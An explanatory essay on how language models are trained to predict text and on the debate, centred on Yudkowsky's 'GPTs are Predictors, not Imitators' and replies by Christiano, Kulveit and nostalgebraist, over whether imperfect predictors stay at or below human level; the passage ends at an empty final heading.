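# Whether imperfect text predictors can stay at or below human cognitive level

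## What a text predictor learns to do, and what "human level" can mean

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers first train it on an enormous quantity of text, then build chat assistants and coding tools from the result. Because people wrote most of the training text, a model that only learns to predict it might seem able to match the writers but not surpass them.

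Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, rejected that inference in an essay on OpenAI's GPT models, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. He argued that the difficulty of predicting all the text on the internet does not stop at the intelligence of the smartest person who wrote any of it. A commenter agreed that a perfect predictor would have to be very smart, but objected that nobody had given a reason to expect real models, with limited size and limited data, to get anywhere near perfection. The dispute is therefore about whether imperfect predictors can stay at or below the human level. To follow it, one needs to know what the training rewards and what "human level" refers to, because people use the phrase for at least four different things.

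### Training by guessing the next token

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) compares the training to a guessing game that the mathematician Claude Shannon devised around 1950. One player picks a passage and the other guesses it piece by piece, learning the right answer after each guess. In the textbook's simplified example, the model has read "So long and thanks for" and gives a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". A real model assigns a probability to every token in a vocabulary of tens of thousands. The correct answer is whichever token comes next in the passage, so no person has to label anything.

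The penalty for a guess, called the loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the model gave the true token a probability of 0.5, the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69 nats. If it gave 0.01, the loss is 4.6 nats. The loss is zero when the true token's probability is 1, and it rises by 0.69 nats each time that probability halves. The formula uses only the true token's probability, but all the probabilities must add up to 1, so any probability given to wrong tokens is unavailable to the true one. The loss on a passage is the average over its tokens.

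Training changes the network's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens of text. After each batch of text, gradient descent calculates which direction of change in each weight would have lowered the loss, then moves the weight a small step that way. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, the training program always gives the model the true text so far, even where its own prediction was wrong. The model therefore never builds on its own mistakes during training, which becomes important once it starts to write.

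This stage produces a base model. The procedure doesn't specify how the model should arrive at its probabilities. Knowing spelling, grammar, the names of novelists or the rules of arithmetic lowers the loss on some of the text, and gradient descent adjusts the model towards whatever lowers the loss.

### What the loss contains

Some of the loss is unavoidable. A writer might follow "The food was" with "delicious", "expensive" or "bland", an example from *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020). Even a predictor with a perfect model of how people write could only give each word its correct probability.

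Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, separate this unavoidable part from the rest. Let p(w) be the true probability that people continue a given context with the word w, and q(w) the probability that the model gives it. Words turn up with frequency p, and each costs log(1/q), so on average:

expected loss = Σ p(w) · log(1/q(w))

Now log(1/q) is the same as log(1/p) + log(p/q), and the sum splits in two:

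expected loss = Σ p(w) · log(1/p(w)) + Σ p(w) · log(p(w)/q(w))

The first sum is the entropy, which depends only on the text and is the lowest loss any predictor could reach, even with unlimited computation and full knowledge of p. The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the model's. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. Training cannot change the entropy, so it can lower the loss only by shrinking the divergence.

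Suppose, for example, that after a certain phrase people write "all" three times in four and "the" one time in four. The entropy is 0.56 nats, and a model that gives the two words probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 has exactly that average loss. A model that gives each word 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69 nats, of which 0.13 is divergence. A model that gives "all" 0.99 and "the" 0.01 has an average loss of 1.16 nats, the highest of the three, although the word it ranks first is right three times in four. A model minimizes its loss by matching how often people write each word, which takes more than picking the most likely one.

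We cannot tell from a model's loss alone how much of it is entropy; we also need to know what people would have written. Arora and Goyal use a sentence made famous by the computer scientist Terry Winograd, in which city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". A person asked who feared violence is certain that it was the councilmen, so the entropy of the answer is zero. A model that gives councilmen and demonstrators equal probability has a loss of 0.69 nats, all of it divergence, because it has misunderstood the sentence. A model that predicts a fair coin toss with the same even split also has a loss of 0.69 nats, but all of it is entropy.

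The lowest loss any model has reached on a body of text is an upper bound on the text's entropy, because the divergence cannot be negative. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) uses the lowest loss among the models it compares as a rough estimate of the entropy, and gets about 0.71 bits per byte for its collection of texts (a bit is 0.69 nats). This estimate is good only if at least one of those models is already close to the true distribution, which is in doubt. Researchers try to estimate the remaining gap with scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate loss to model size and amount of training text.

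The distribution p describes the text that all people together write, not how well a human reader would guess the next word. A model can therefore fall far short of p and still guess the next word better than any person.

### From predictor to writer

A base model generates text through sampling. A program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating these steps until the passage ends. In the textbook example, the program might draw "all", after which the model gives "the" a probability of 0.77.

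Always taking the most probable token produces generic, repetitive prose. Sampling strictly by the probabilities produces some odd words, because the many unlikely tokens together have a sizeable share of the probability. Most systems therefore use a setting called temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities before a token is drawn. In the four-word example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. Two people who sample from the same model at different temperatures can form different opinions of how well it writes, even though its weights haven't changed.

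Base models also make poor assistants. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an early GPT model's response to the request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old: it wrote another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. As a prediction this is reasonable, since on the web one exercise often follows another. Developers change such behaviour through three further stages of training:

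- Instruction tuning continues next-token training on a special collection of instructions and good responses, and computes the loss on the responses only.
- Preference alignment shows the model pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the one that a judge preferred more probable.
- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards sets problems with checkable answers, mathematics above all, and makes outputs more likely when they turn out to be correct, whether or not a person ever wrote anything like them.

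After the last two stages, the model's probabilities are no longer meant to match the distribution of human text, so strictly only the base model is a "text predictor". A current assistant has been through all the stages, so its achievements do not by themselves show what prediction training can or cannot produce.

### Four readings of "human level"

The most literal reading of "human level" compares people and models at the task the models are trained on. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people guess the next token of web text. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 56% for OpenAI's GPT-3. The gap narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, so people's unfamiliarity with word fragments may explain some of it.

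Models may not need greater intelligence to predict text better than people do. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) attributes their advantage largely to memory. A model that has stored Elvis Presley's birthplace can predict "Tupelo" where a reader who never learned it cannot, and this difference doesn't depend on reasoning. An English-speaking child has met at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion. Models also keep every earlier word of a long text available, while readers forget a novel's minor characters. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) similarly suggests that models may predict better because they store more general knowledge than people do, and that they may still be poor at planning.

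"Human level" can also describe the text a model generates, and the quality of that text can differ greatly from the model's skill at prediction. In another experiment, Shlegeris and colleagues asked people to judge how likely one candidate token was compared with another, and even the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, estimated this better than they did. Yet people write more coherent text than GPT-2. The researchers' explanation is that a writer needs only one sensible continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones and account for features of the text that no reader would notice or care about.

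Models have improved greatly as writers since then, but it is still puzzling that tiny models already predicted text better than people yet did so much worse at practical tasks, and that further progress in prediction kept making models better at everything else. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024) lists this among the field's anomalies. The essay suggests, without measuring it, that people predict the *important* tokens better. An average over all tokens would hide that, because it gives a comma the same weight as a word that is crucial to an argument.

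Another reason is that the context is always genuine text during training but includes the model's own output during sampling. A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, explaining an argument by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, described a chess commentary in which ChatGPT announced the capture of a queen that was still on the board, then continued as if the capture had happened. Each such mistake takes the text further from anything in the training data. Others replied that people also make mistakes, and notice and repair them. How quickly errors accumulate is an empirical question, and the answer may differ a good deal between models.

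A perfect predictor, with zero divergence from human text, would still make human mistakes. Sampled at the standard temperature of 1, it would reproduce human writing in its existing proportions, including the errors. Given the opening of a weak student's essay, it would continue with a weak student's essay. A third reading of "human level" therefore refers to the best performance anyone can get from the model by prompting or further training, rather than to its typical output. Drawing out this performance is usually called elicitation.

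Putting a few solved examples in the prompt can improve a model's performance, and so can including worked steps of reasoning, which lead the model to produce such steps before its answer. Jurafsky and Martin report that even examples with wrong answers can help, and conclude that examples mainly show the model the task and the format to use. If so, the model already had much of the ability, but the plain request failed to bring it out. Tests of elicited performance therefore set a lower limit on what a model can do, since someone may later find a better prompt.

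The remaining reading concerns the computation inside the model. Astral Codex Ten's essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that we can infer little about it from the training objective. Evolution selected human brains for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a sum is not thinking about reproduction. Similarly, training for prediction may produce procedures that look nothing like a table of which word follows which. The essay cites Anthropic research on how the company's model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. Roughly, the network represents its position in the line as a point on a curve in a six-dimensional space, and compares positions by rotating the curve.

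This is real calculation, learned through prediction training, but it is one narrow case, close to counting characters. Most predictions don't show how the model made them. A model that completes "The square root of 4 is" with "2" may have computed the root or memorized a common sentence. Researchers can tell which only by testing it on problems whose answers are not in the training text, or by looking inside the network.

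The two sides in the dispute over Yudkowsky's essay often meant different things by "human level", so their observations can both be true of the same model. Yudkowsky used the difficulty of predicting text to infer what abilities a model would need to do it well, while granting that GPT-4 was still less smart than a human in many ways. A commenter objected that sampled text was only vaguely plausible and full of mistakes that no human source would make.

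Much of the interest in the question comes from safety. Early writers on AI alignment worried about agents, which Astral Codex Ten describes as systems that pursue a built-in goal without further human intervention. Some people have hoped that a model that stayed near human level because of how it was built would be less dangerous than such an agent.

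## The argument that predicting text has no human ceiling

Yudkowsky published *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* on 8 April 2023, less than a month after OpenAI released GPT-4. He was answering a view that one commenter had heard from skilled Google engineers. They reasoned that even a huge network has to stop at human-level intelligence because the internet is at human level.

Cleo Nardo had already rejected the same view in *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, after stating it more fully. The argument for the view is that nobody knows the genome of the next pandemic virus, so it isn't on the internet, and a model can predict the internet without knowing it. The same goes for proofs too hard for any mathematician. On this view, it seems that a model could predict everything by modelling the people who write, who have only human abilities.

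Yudkowsky's answer starts with the claim that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it, depending on where the words came from. A writer can put down whatever comes to mind, but a predictor has to give a high probability to the particular words the writer chose.

### What the writer does and what the predictor has to do

Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The person who made the list could multiply 83 by 97 and write "8051, 83, 97". A predictor given 8051 has to factor it before it can assign a high probability to 83, after which a simple division gives 97. Trial and error is enough for four digits. For a product hundreds of digits long, nobody has published a method that would finish in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer, although multiplying the primes still takes a fraction of a second. Yudkowsky took it as obvious that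 GPT models would fail at this with large primes. He used the list to show that a text can be harder to predict than it was to write.

His next example uses a hash function, which scrambles any text into a short string of characters. With a good hash function, nobody knows how to recover the text except by guessing. Anyone can publish a list of hashes, each followed by its original phrase, by running the function on some phrases. The predictor gets the hash first and has to work out the phrase.

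The loss on a list of hashes, each followed by the phrase that produced it, shows how much skill a model is missing. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64 characters, each one of 16 symbols. A model that can't connect the hash with the phrase can do no better than give every symbol a probability of 1/16, for a loss of 2.77 nats per character, or 177 nats for the whole hash. The hash then doesn't help it predict the phrase. But the phrase completely determines the hash, so for a predictor with unlimited computation, the loss on the pair would be no higher than on the phrase alone. The 177 nats are therefore divergence, not entropy, and a better grasp of how people write would not remove them.

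Yudkowsky contrasted this with a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which one network produces samples and another is trained to tell them from real ones. The first network could produce convincing hash lists the way a person does, by choosing a phrase, hashing it and printing the hash first. A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* explained why prediction training doesn't lead to this method. The training program scores the model on a phrase somebody else chose, so the model learns to write a random string that looks like a hash, followed by unrelated text. The contrast only holds for lists written from scratch, because completing a text that someone else began is even harder for a GAN than for a predictor, as the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano noted. Still, the hash example changed the Google engineers' minds.

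Much ordinary text, like a list of hashes, is harder to predict than to write. Researchers writing the results section of a paper report what they observed, but a predictor that has read only the introduction and methods has to anticipate the outcome. A commenter on *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* remarked that if humans could do that, they wouldn't have needed to run the experiment. The same commenter also mentioned records of stock prices, and Yudkowsky mentioned news stories, whose reporters only have to write down what happened that day. Yudkowsky credited the general point to Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, who described text as a shadow of the processes that cause it, so learning to predict the text means learning to predict those processes. Part of any experimental result is noise, which belongs to the entropy. The rest depends on how the world works, and a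 predictor that understood the world better than the researchers did would have a lower loss on their paper.

People also make mistakes, and a predictor has to predict them. Suppose a pupil writes that 7 × 8 is 54. The pupil only had to misremember, but predicting the mistake requires knowing that pupils like this one often get this product wrong and that 54 is a more likely slip than 55. Yudkowsky compared such a predictor to an actress who plays an error-prone person without being equally error-prone herself.

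Another difficulty comes from the time that writers take. Someone may work on a page for days, or spend an hour trying out and discarding verses for a rap battle. A GPT model passes the text through a fixed series of layers (Yudkowsky loosely put it at 200 for GPT-4) and then has to give its probabilities for the next token. Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, pointed out that people also improvise rap battles, but a carefully edited essay would illustrate the same point. The handicap is somewhat reduced because the model gets a fresh pass for every token and can read the writer's finished words up to that point. It matters most where the writer's planning doesn't show in the text yet, as when a poet chooses the first line of a verse to prepare a rhyme in the fourth.

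In what Yudkowsky called perhaps the simplest example, a person asked to make up random words says "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". This takes no skill, since any sounds would do. A mind that had heard the first three words, and perhaps read everything the speaker ever posted on social media, might give "mongo" a probability of 20%. Its loss on that word would be 1.6 nats, compared with 13.8 nats for a predictor that considered a million nonsense words equally likely. Yudkowsky said that GPT models were not at this level. He argued that a mind that could do this could also play the speaker convincingly, and that nobody would conclude from the performance that it was only as intelligent as the speaker.

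### Text that comes from the whole world

In *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, Nardo argues that it is a mistake to treat people as the only source of what they write. People report on things outside themselves, and a model that predicted their reports perfectly would have to model those things too. Nardo suggests imagining that the whole universe wrote the internet, and that humans are just the part of it that touches the keyboard.

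The chess program Stockfish plays far better than any person, and people post games between copies of it online. Someone who posts a game may barely know the rules, but a model can predict the moves well only by finding the ones Stockfish would choose. A model that played superhuman chess would therefore have a lower loss on existing internet text. Nardo was willing to say that a model had learned chess if its weights contained a working chess engine, or if someone could build a short, fast chess program around the model. Such a program would give the model the moves so far, under a heading that announces a game between two Stockfish engines, and play whatever move it predicts. Chess is a better example than hashing in one respect, because a program that does the task already exists and runs on an ordinary laptop, whereas nobody has a program that reverses SHA-256.

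The argument depends on what people have posted. On the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, a commenter called titotal imagined a model trained on every chess game between humans and none played by computers. titotal argued that the model would learn to predict how a player like Magnus Carlsen thinks at his best, and that Stockfish would easily beat it. Tom Shlomi replied that texts often give an outcome before the events that led to it. If game records name the winner before the moves, a good enough predictor could play at a superhuman level when the heading lists White as the winner.

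Bayes' rule shows what this heading does. For a given position,

P(move | White wins) ∝ P(move) · P(White wins | move)

where P(move) is the probability that a human player would choose the move. The heading makes strong moves more likely, so the model should play better than the average game it learned from. But a brilliant move that people almost never consider has a very small P(move), and it stays improbable even if it wins by force. titotal couldn't rule out that a future model would beat the best human in this way, but thought that it would still be matching patterns in human games, a limitation that Stockfish doesn't have.

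A commenter on Nardo's post mentioned a simpler way a model could exceed any individual. Human experts specialize, so a model that only equalled each expert in their own field would be far more capable than any one of them.

AGI Friday, a weekly newsletter about AI, restated the argument in the summer of 2026 in *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, using an example it credited to Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares. Doctors write case histories of patients with a new disease they don't understand. A bat farmer comes in with a cough and later develops a fever, which the doctor writes down. A model predicting this text has to predict the fever before reading about it. A weak model can guess it because "cough" and "fever" often occur together. To keep improving, according to the newsletter, a model will at some point have to form a theory of the disease, and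 could then also predict which medicine would help. The newsletter concluded that there is no clear ceiling on how smart such models could get, which doesn't mean that they are already smarter than people.

The doctors are a better example than the hash list because medical notes are common and the missing knowledge is valuable. The weak step is "at some point". A model could improve for a long time by collecting finer associations between symptoms, ages and occupations, and the example doesn't show when a theory would become a more efficient way to lower the loss. As a sign of progress, the newsletter reported that an old Llama model gave three as the number of faces on each half of a cube cut in two, while modern models get such questions right, though reinforcement learning may explain part of the improvement.

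### A weak claim and a strong one

These examples support the weak claim that prediction training keeps rewarding improvement after a model has reached human ability. A model exactly as capable as the best human at everything would still have avoidable loss on lists of factors, engine games and results sections, and any change to its weights that helped it predict these texts would lower its loss. One valid example is enough to prove this, so it doesn't matter if some of the others are far-fetched.

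Yudkowsky made a stronger claim near the end of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, calling it "naked mathematical truth" that the models' training task is "harder than being an actual human". He said it would be surprising if the models ended up thinking the way humans do, since the task is both different and harder. He doubted that a model works mainly as an all-purpose imitator of people, with some less intelligent part that decides whom to imitate. He thought that working out who is speaking, precisely enough to expect "mongo", was harder than saying the word. Similarly, people who predict how a flint handaxe will chip don't do so mostly by behaving like a handaxe.

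In December 2024, during a review of older posts on the forum LessWrong, one reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* asked whether its argument was a motte-and-bailey, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim would be that the models' task is harder than the task of being a human. The reviewer considered this false because being a human has no upper limit either, since more intelligent people are better at making predictions and achieving their goals. The modest claim, that being a human isn't enough to solve the models' task, is true, and the reviewer thought Yudkowsky had retreated to it in the comments. The reviewer saw the same problem in the title. Yudkowsky had shown that the training task is prediction, but whether "predictor" also describes the trained model was still debatable.

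Yudkowsky may have retreated in an exchange with Kulveit, who accepted that prediction has no human ceiling but thought the comparison with being human was a kind of category mistake. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky replied that he meant that "being an actual human is not enough to solve GPT's task", and that he had never meant to compare this task with every kind of work a brain could be regarded as doing. He agreed that predicting text perfectly is not harder in principle than perfectly solving the tasks humans evolved to solve, and he didn't think he had said it was.

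During the later review, another commenter defended the disputed sentence, arguing that predicting text is harder than being a human *as well as a human does it*. The commenter added that the same is true of practically all tasks, including chess and calculating the digits of pi, though many people get this wrong. Yudkowsky confirmed that he meant the sentence this way.

That reading makes the sentence true but reduces it to the weak claim. If almost any task is "harder than being human" in this sense, then we can't infer from the difficulty of predicting text how a model will do it. The reviewer likewise said that an argument that models will think differently should rest on how different the task is, and that its difficulty adds little. Some of the differences are real, such as the fixed number of layers per token, but the gap may be narrower than Yudkowsky suggested. Astral Codex Ten describes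 predictive coding, a neuroscience theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting sensory input and adjusting its connections accordingly, as a close though inexact analogue of next-token training. We therefore have to study the models to find out how far they think as people do.

### What the weak claim leaves open

The weak claim refutes the inference that a model cannot exceed people because people wrote its training text. Anyone who expects a text predictor to stay at human level, whether they find that reassuring or mean it as a criticism, needs another reason.

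The argument doesn't establish what any particular model has learned. Nardo noted that a network's architecture might be unable to hold a good chess engine, but that this limit would come from the architecture rather than from who wrote the text. What a model learns also depends on the amount of training text and computation, and on the share of the text that calls for superhuman skill. Suppose that one token in a million calls for such a skill, and that learning it would reduce a model's loss on each of those tokens by 10 nats. The model's average loss would fall by only 0.00001 nats, and training might reduce the loss much more by teaching it names, dates and turns of phrase. The December 2024 reviewer added that the question had become academic, since developers were by then also training models on synthetic data and human feedback.

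Christiano and Kulveit both agreed that prediction has no human ceiling, but they doubted that the difficulty of perfect prediction is much evidence about models whose predictions are far from perfect.

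## The reply that an imperfect predictor need not be superhuman

Christiano agreed with most of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. He thought it best to regard GPT models as predictors, and he expected them to think in ways very unlike people and to become much smarter than people in the limit. But he objected to the claim that the training task is harder than being a human. He wrote that perfect prediction is obviously harder than being a human, but that a learner can keep improving at prediction more or less indefinitely, and that GPT-4 was nowhere near perfect prediction. We can therefore infer little about GPT-4 from the difficulty of a perfect score.

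Christiano also argued that if we think of humans as optimizing their genetic fitness, near-perfect fitness is probably harder to reach than near-perfect prediction. He added that reaching GPT-4's actual loss is probably much easier than doing what humans do as well as they do it. He offered no measurements for either judgement. By "easier" he presumably meant that the task takes less intelligence. He can't have meant that people would find GPT-4's task easy, since they guess the next token worse than much weaker models do.

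### A game with an encrypted move

A reader asked why the difficulty of a task should stop being meaningful when training ends short of perfection. Christiano replied with a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which the player sees the opponent's move in advance, encrypted with RSA, a common encryption method. To win every game, the player has to break the encryption. (This assumes that RSA is used with random padding. Otherwise the player could encrypt "rock", "paper" and "scissors" and see which result matched.) In one sense, then, the game is much harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years.

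But a player who ignores the encrypted message and picks moves at random wins a third of the games. If training produces a player that wins only that often, we can't infer how clever it is from the difficulty of perfect play.

The player can also do better than chance without any code-breaking. If opponents choose rock 40% of the time, and paper and scissors 30% each, always playing paper wins 40% of the games. A player who predicts that the three moves are equally likely has a loss of 1.10 nats per move, one who has learned the opponents' habits has a loss of 1.09, and a code-breaker would have a loss of zero. The small improvement from 1.10 to 1.09 comes from knowing people and doesn't bring the player any closer to breaking RSA.

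The analogy shows that we have to find out what abilities a model needed to get its score, rather than infer them from what a perfect score would require. It doesn't show that language models' abilities are small, because they do far better than chance and predicting text is less all-or-nothing than this game. Christiano regarded this as an empirical question because he expected AI to transform the world well before models came near the limit. He suggested comparing a model's direct forecasts with those it reaches by writing out a person's reasoning.

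### People also have a task with no ceiling

Kulveit made a related point by comparing models with brains, which also learn partly through prediction. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a child who learns to add partly because only addition correctly predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". The brain's prediction task has no ceiling either, because perfectly predicting the signals from one's own retinas would require understanding practically everything understandable in the observable universe. A friend of Kulveit's analysed the Large Hadron Collider data that led to the discovery of the Higgs boson, work that required a human brain to have a predictive model of what the detectors would record after enormous numbers of particle collisions.

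Yet human brains learn from a task of unlimited difficulty and still stop at human ability, because they have limited energy, time and experience. So we can't infer how able a language model will become from the unlimited difficulty of text prediction alone. Kulveit therefore thought we should compare the designs and limits of brains and language models. He developed the comparison in a workshop paper, *Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, 2023), which treats language models as unusual cases of active inference, a theory in which a mind reduces its prediction errors both by learning and by changing the world.

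Kulveit also doubted that predicting text and functioning as a person could be ranked by difficulty once we specify how well someone has to do them. People couldn't predict text as well as GPT-4 does, and GPT-4 would fail at functioning as a person. Similarly, a phone can store a random 50,000-digit number and a person can't, but nobody concludes that the phone is more intelligent. Here Kulveit disagreed with Christiano, who was willing to say which task was probably easier.

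Kulveit argued that a mind with limited resources has to decide where prediction is worth the effort. He used this to answer the example of the speaker who makes up the word "mongo". A mind that could give that word a probability of 20% would need so much data and such readily available computation that he considered it far beyond superintelligence. A merely very smart mind would see that the speaker was producing random words and put its effort elsewhere. He pointed out that some people try to predict winning lottery numbers because they would gain a great deal by succeeding, but we can't infer much about their abilities from this.

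He treated human mistakes in the same way, dividing them roughly into systematic and random ones. One pupil might always subtract the smaller digit from the larger, whichever is on top. Given 52 − 38, this pupil takes 2 from 8 and 3 from 5, and writes 26 instead of 14. The easiest way to predict the pupil's answers is to carry out the same faulty procedure, which takes no more work than it took the pupil. Another pupil might subtract correctly but make a careless slip in two answers out of a hundred. A predictor can easily learn how often the slips occur. To predict *which* answers will contain them, it would need information about the pupil's state of mind at each moment, and the text contains hardly any. Even predicting every slip perfectly would reduce its average loss by only about 0.1 nats per answer.

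This weakens Yudkowsky's comparison of the predictor with an actress far more capable than the character she plays. A predictor may match systematic mistakes by doing much the same thing as the person, and may leave random ones unpredicted. But Kulveit said only that reproducing the human process is *often* the simplest way to predict the text. When a writer has reached a conclusion after days of thought, retracing all of it takes a lot of computation, and a model may do better with a very different method. He therefore thought that limited resources could lead models either to think as people do or to predict them in a highly non-human way.

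### Whether lower loss brings intelligence soon enough

Neither reply says how much ability a model gains as its predictions improve. The blogger nostalgebraist, or nost for short, had identified this as the weak point in the case for ever larger models two years earlier. nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, reconstructed that case as four premises:

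- Developers can keep lowering the loss by adding computation and training text, without new ideas except perhaps in hardware, so somebody will do it.
- The loss could keep falling all the way to the entropy of text, though it might stop earlier if the remaining patterns are too hard for the models.
- A model that had learned every pattern in its training text would have a large fraction of all human abilities. For instance, it could write a textbook on étale cohomology, an advanced branch of mathematics, or translate between any two languages that some linguist can translate between.
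- As the loss falls, models become smarter fast enough to matter.

nost accepted everything except the premise about speed. The rest of the argument describes a destination and says that models are moving towards it, but without a speed it gives no reason to expect them to arrive within anyone's lifetime. Perhaps a noticeable gain in intelligence takes ten times as much computation and data. Perhaps it takes 10 to the power of 100 times as much.

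Suppose, for illustration, that each tenfold increase in computation removes 11% of the remaining loss above the entropy. Six such increases, a factor of a million, then halve this excess loss. Removing 99% of it takes about 40 tenfold increases, which no developer could ever pay for. If a model starts to reason like a good scientist when half the excess loss has gone, the other premises are a practical forecast. If that requires removing 99%, they can all be true without ever making a practical difference. nost imagined a still worse case, in which most of the abilities we care about depend on removing a final amount of loss so small that researchers would need vastly larger test sets to tell it from noise.

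Supporters of the premise cited experience. nost quotes the essayist Gwern, who had found the idea of intelligence through prediction logically sound but unconvincing, because other methods that work in theory would need computers bigger than the universe. He changed his mind after GPT-3, which had roughly half the loss of GPT-2 and much more knowledge and flexibility.

nost wasn't sure how much it had gained. Most of the tests put solved examples in GPT-3's prompt, and on most tasks it then did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that had received further training on the task. Either the prompts hid much of GPT-3's ability, or the additional size had brought little. nost leaned towards the view that scale mostly removes noise from abilities that small models already have, and forecast that later models would not be smart in any way that GPT-3 was not.

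That forecast looks badly wrong for today's assistants, though part of their success comes from later stages of training. nost published the essay as an unfinished draft and no longer endorsed all of it. A note added later discusses early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. Performance rose smoothly with model size on some tasks and jumped at around 100 billion weights on others. In *gpt-4 prediction*, a later essay, nost observes that GPT-3 needed more scale to learn fairly simple arithmetic than to become a highly skilled translator. We therefore can't tell from a falling loss when a particular ability will appear, or whether it will appear before one that people find much harder.

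### The slope of the loss at human ability

The best answer to all three critics is that Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on perfect prediction. A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* gave Kulveit this answer, saying the essay was about the slope of the loss for a model with roughly human abilities. A human ceiling would require that slope to be zero, and the examples of experimental results and computer chess show that it isn't. The commenter agreed that the lowest possible loss is a poor guide to what a given system will achieve, but considered this irrelevant to whether training stops rewarding improvement at the human level.

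Kulveit replied that he had never denied the general claim. He objected to one inference in the essay, that because the task is difficult, models would think differently from people. The two sides therefore largely agree about the ceiling.

The answer needs to show more than that a lower loss exists. Because gradient descent moves in small steps, it follows a path only if the early steps already reduce the loss. In the encrypted game, half of a code-breaking method wins no more games than no method. Small changes to a player that knows nothing about the code therefore don't reduce its loss, even though a player with the whole method would have a much lower one. Yudkowsky's list of hashes has the same problem. It is the clearest proof that perfect prediction requires superhuman ability, but it is poor evidence that training leads towards such ability.

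In other examples, small improvements in ability lead to small improvements in prediction, which training can build on. A model that judges chess positions slightly better can give slightly more probability to the moves that a strong engine chose. A model with a rough idea of how an infection spreads can predict a case history a little better than one with no idea, and a more accurate idea helps more. This relationship between ability and prediction doesn't change at the level of the best human.

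### What competes for the same capacity

Training may still not produce a superhuman skill that would lower a network's loss if learning other things would lower it faster. A network has a fixed number of weights and sees a limited amount of text, so learning that skill competes with learning everything else that would reduce the loss.

nost argued that the shape of the loss favours breadth. Raising the probability of the true token from 0.01 to 0.02 saves 0.69 nats, but raising it from 0.50 to 0.51 saves only 0.02. A model therefore gains most by improving where it is worst, and the training text includes everything from physics preprints to clickbait and badly scanned law books from the eighteenth century. nost concluded that models become passable at every kind of text before they master any.

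The same arithmetic also gives some support to the view that an imperfect predictor could become superhuman. A model that lacks a superhuman skill will often assign low probability to the tokens that require it, so learning the skill could greatly reduce the loss on each of those tokens. But such tokens are rare, and whether the skill is worth the capacity it takes up depends on what else the model could use that capacity for.

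In the earlier example, one token in a million calls for a skill that lowers the average loss by 0.00001 nats. The skill might occupy 10 million weights, which could instead store 100,000 facts. If each fact helps with one token in 100 million and saves 5 nats, the facts together lower the average loss by 0.005 nats, 500 times as much as the skill. But a larger model will already have stored the common facts, and the ones left over are rarer. The skill becomes the better use of the weights when the next 100,000 facts each help with fewer than one token in 50 billion, or about 300 tokens in a training text of 15 trillion. These figures are invented, but they show how a small model could achieve a lower loss by ignoring a skill that a large one would learn.

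Training is less likely to produce a superhuman ability if a model can memorize the difficult text instead. A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* expected this to happen with sequences that are nearly impossible to predict, because training may go over them more than once. A model could then reproduce a published list of hashes and phrases without being able to reverse a single new hash. The commenter also thought that a model would improve more by learning from a "sea of easier sequences". The notes *Pushing language models beyond superhuman performance* similarly call neural networks lazy learners that pick up all the easy things before any of the hard ones.

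Even if that is true, superhuman skills need not come late, because what is easy for a network may be hard for a person, as GPT-3's early success at translation and late success at arithmetic suggest. Kulveit called GPT-4 superhuman in breadth because it models the writing of all humanity, much as Amazon's recommendation system serves hundreds of millions of customers better than any one employee could. He thought a person who had studied a single customer's tastes in detail might still recommend products to that customer better, and that GPT-4 needed more examples than people do to learn a pattern. Competition for capacity can therefore delay a given skill for a long time without holding a model at human level in everything.

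Training does not reserve extra capacity for the tokens people care about. In "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of", a reader wants to know whether the model can name the country, but "rainy" and "capital" count as much as "Kenya". A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* found it remarkable that, despite this, GPT-4 rivalled people at the things they care about. The commenter compared it to a science fiction writer who only wants to write better stories but ends up rivalling top scientists. This suggests that useful abilities can get a good share of the capacity, at least up to GPT-4's level, though some of GPT-4's usefulness came from further training after the prediction stage.

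### The questions that remain

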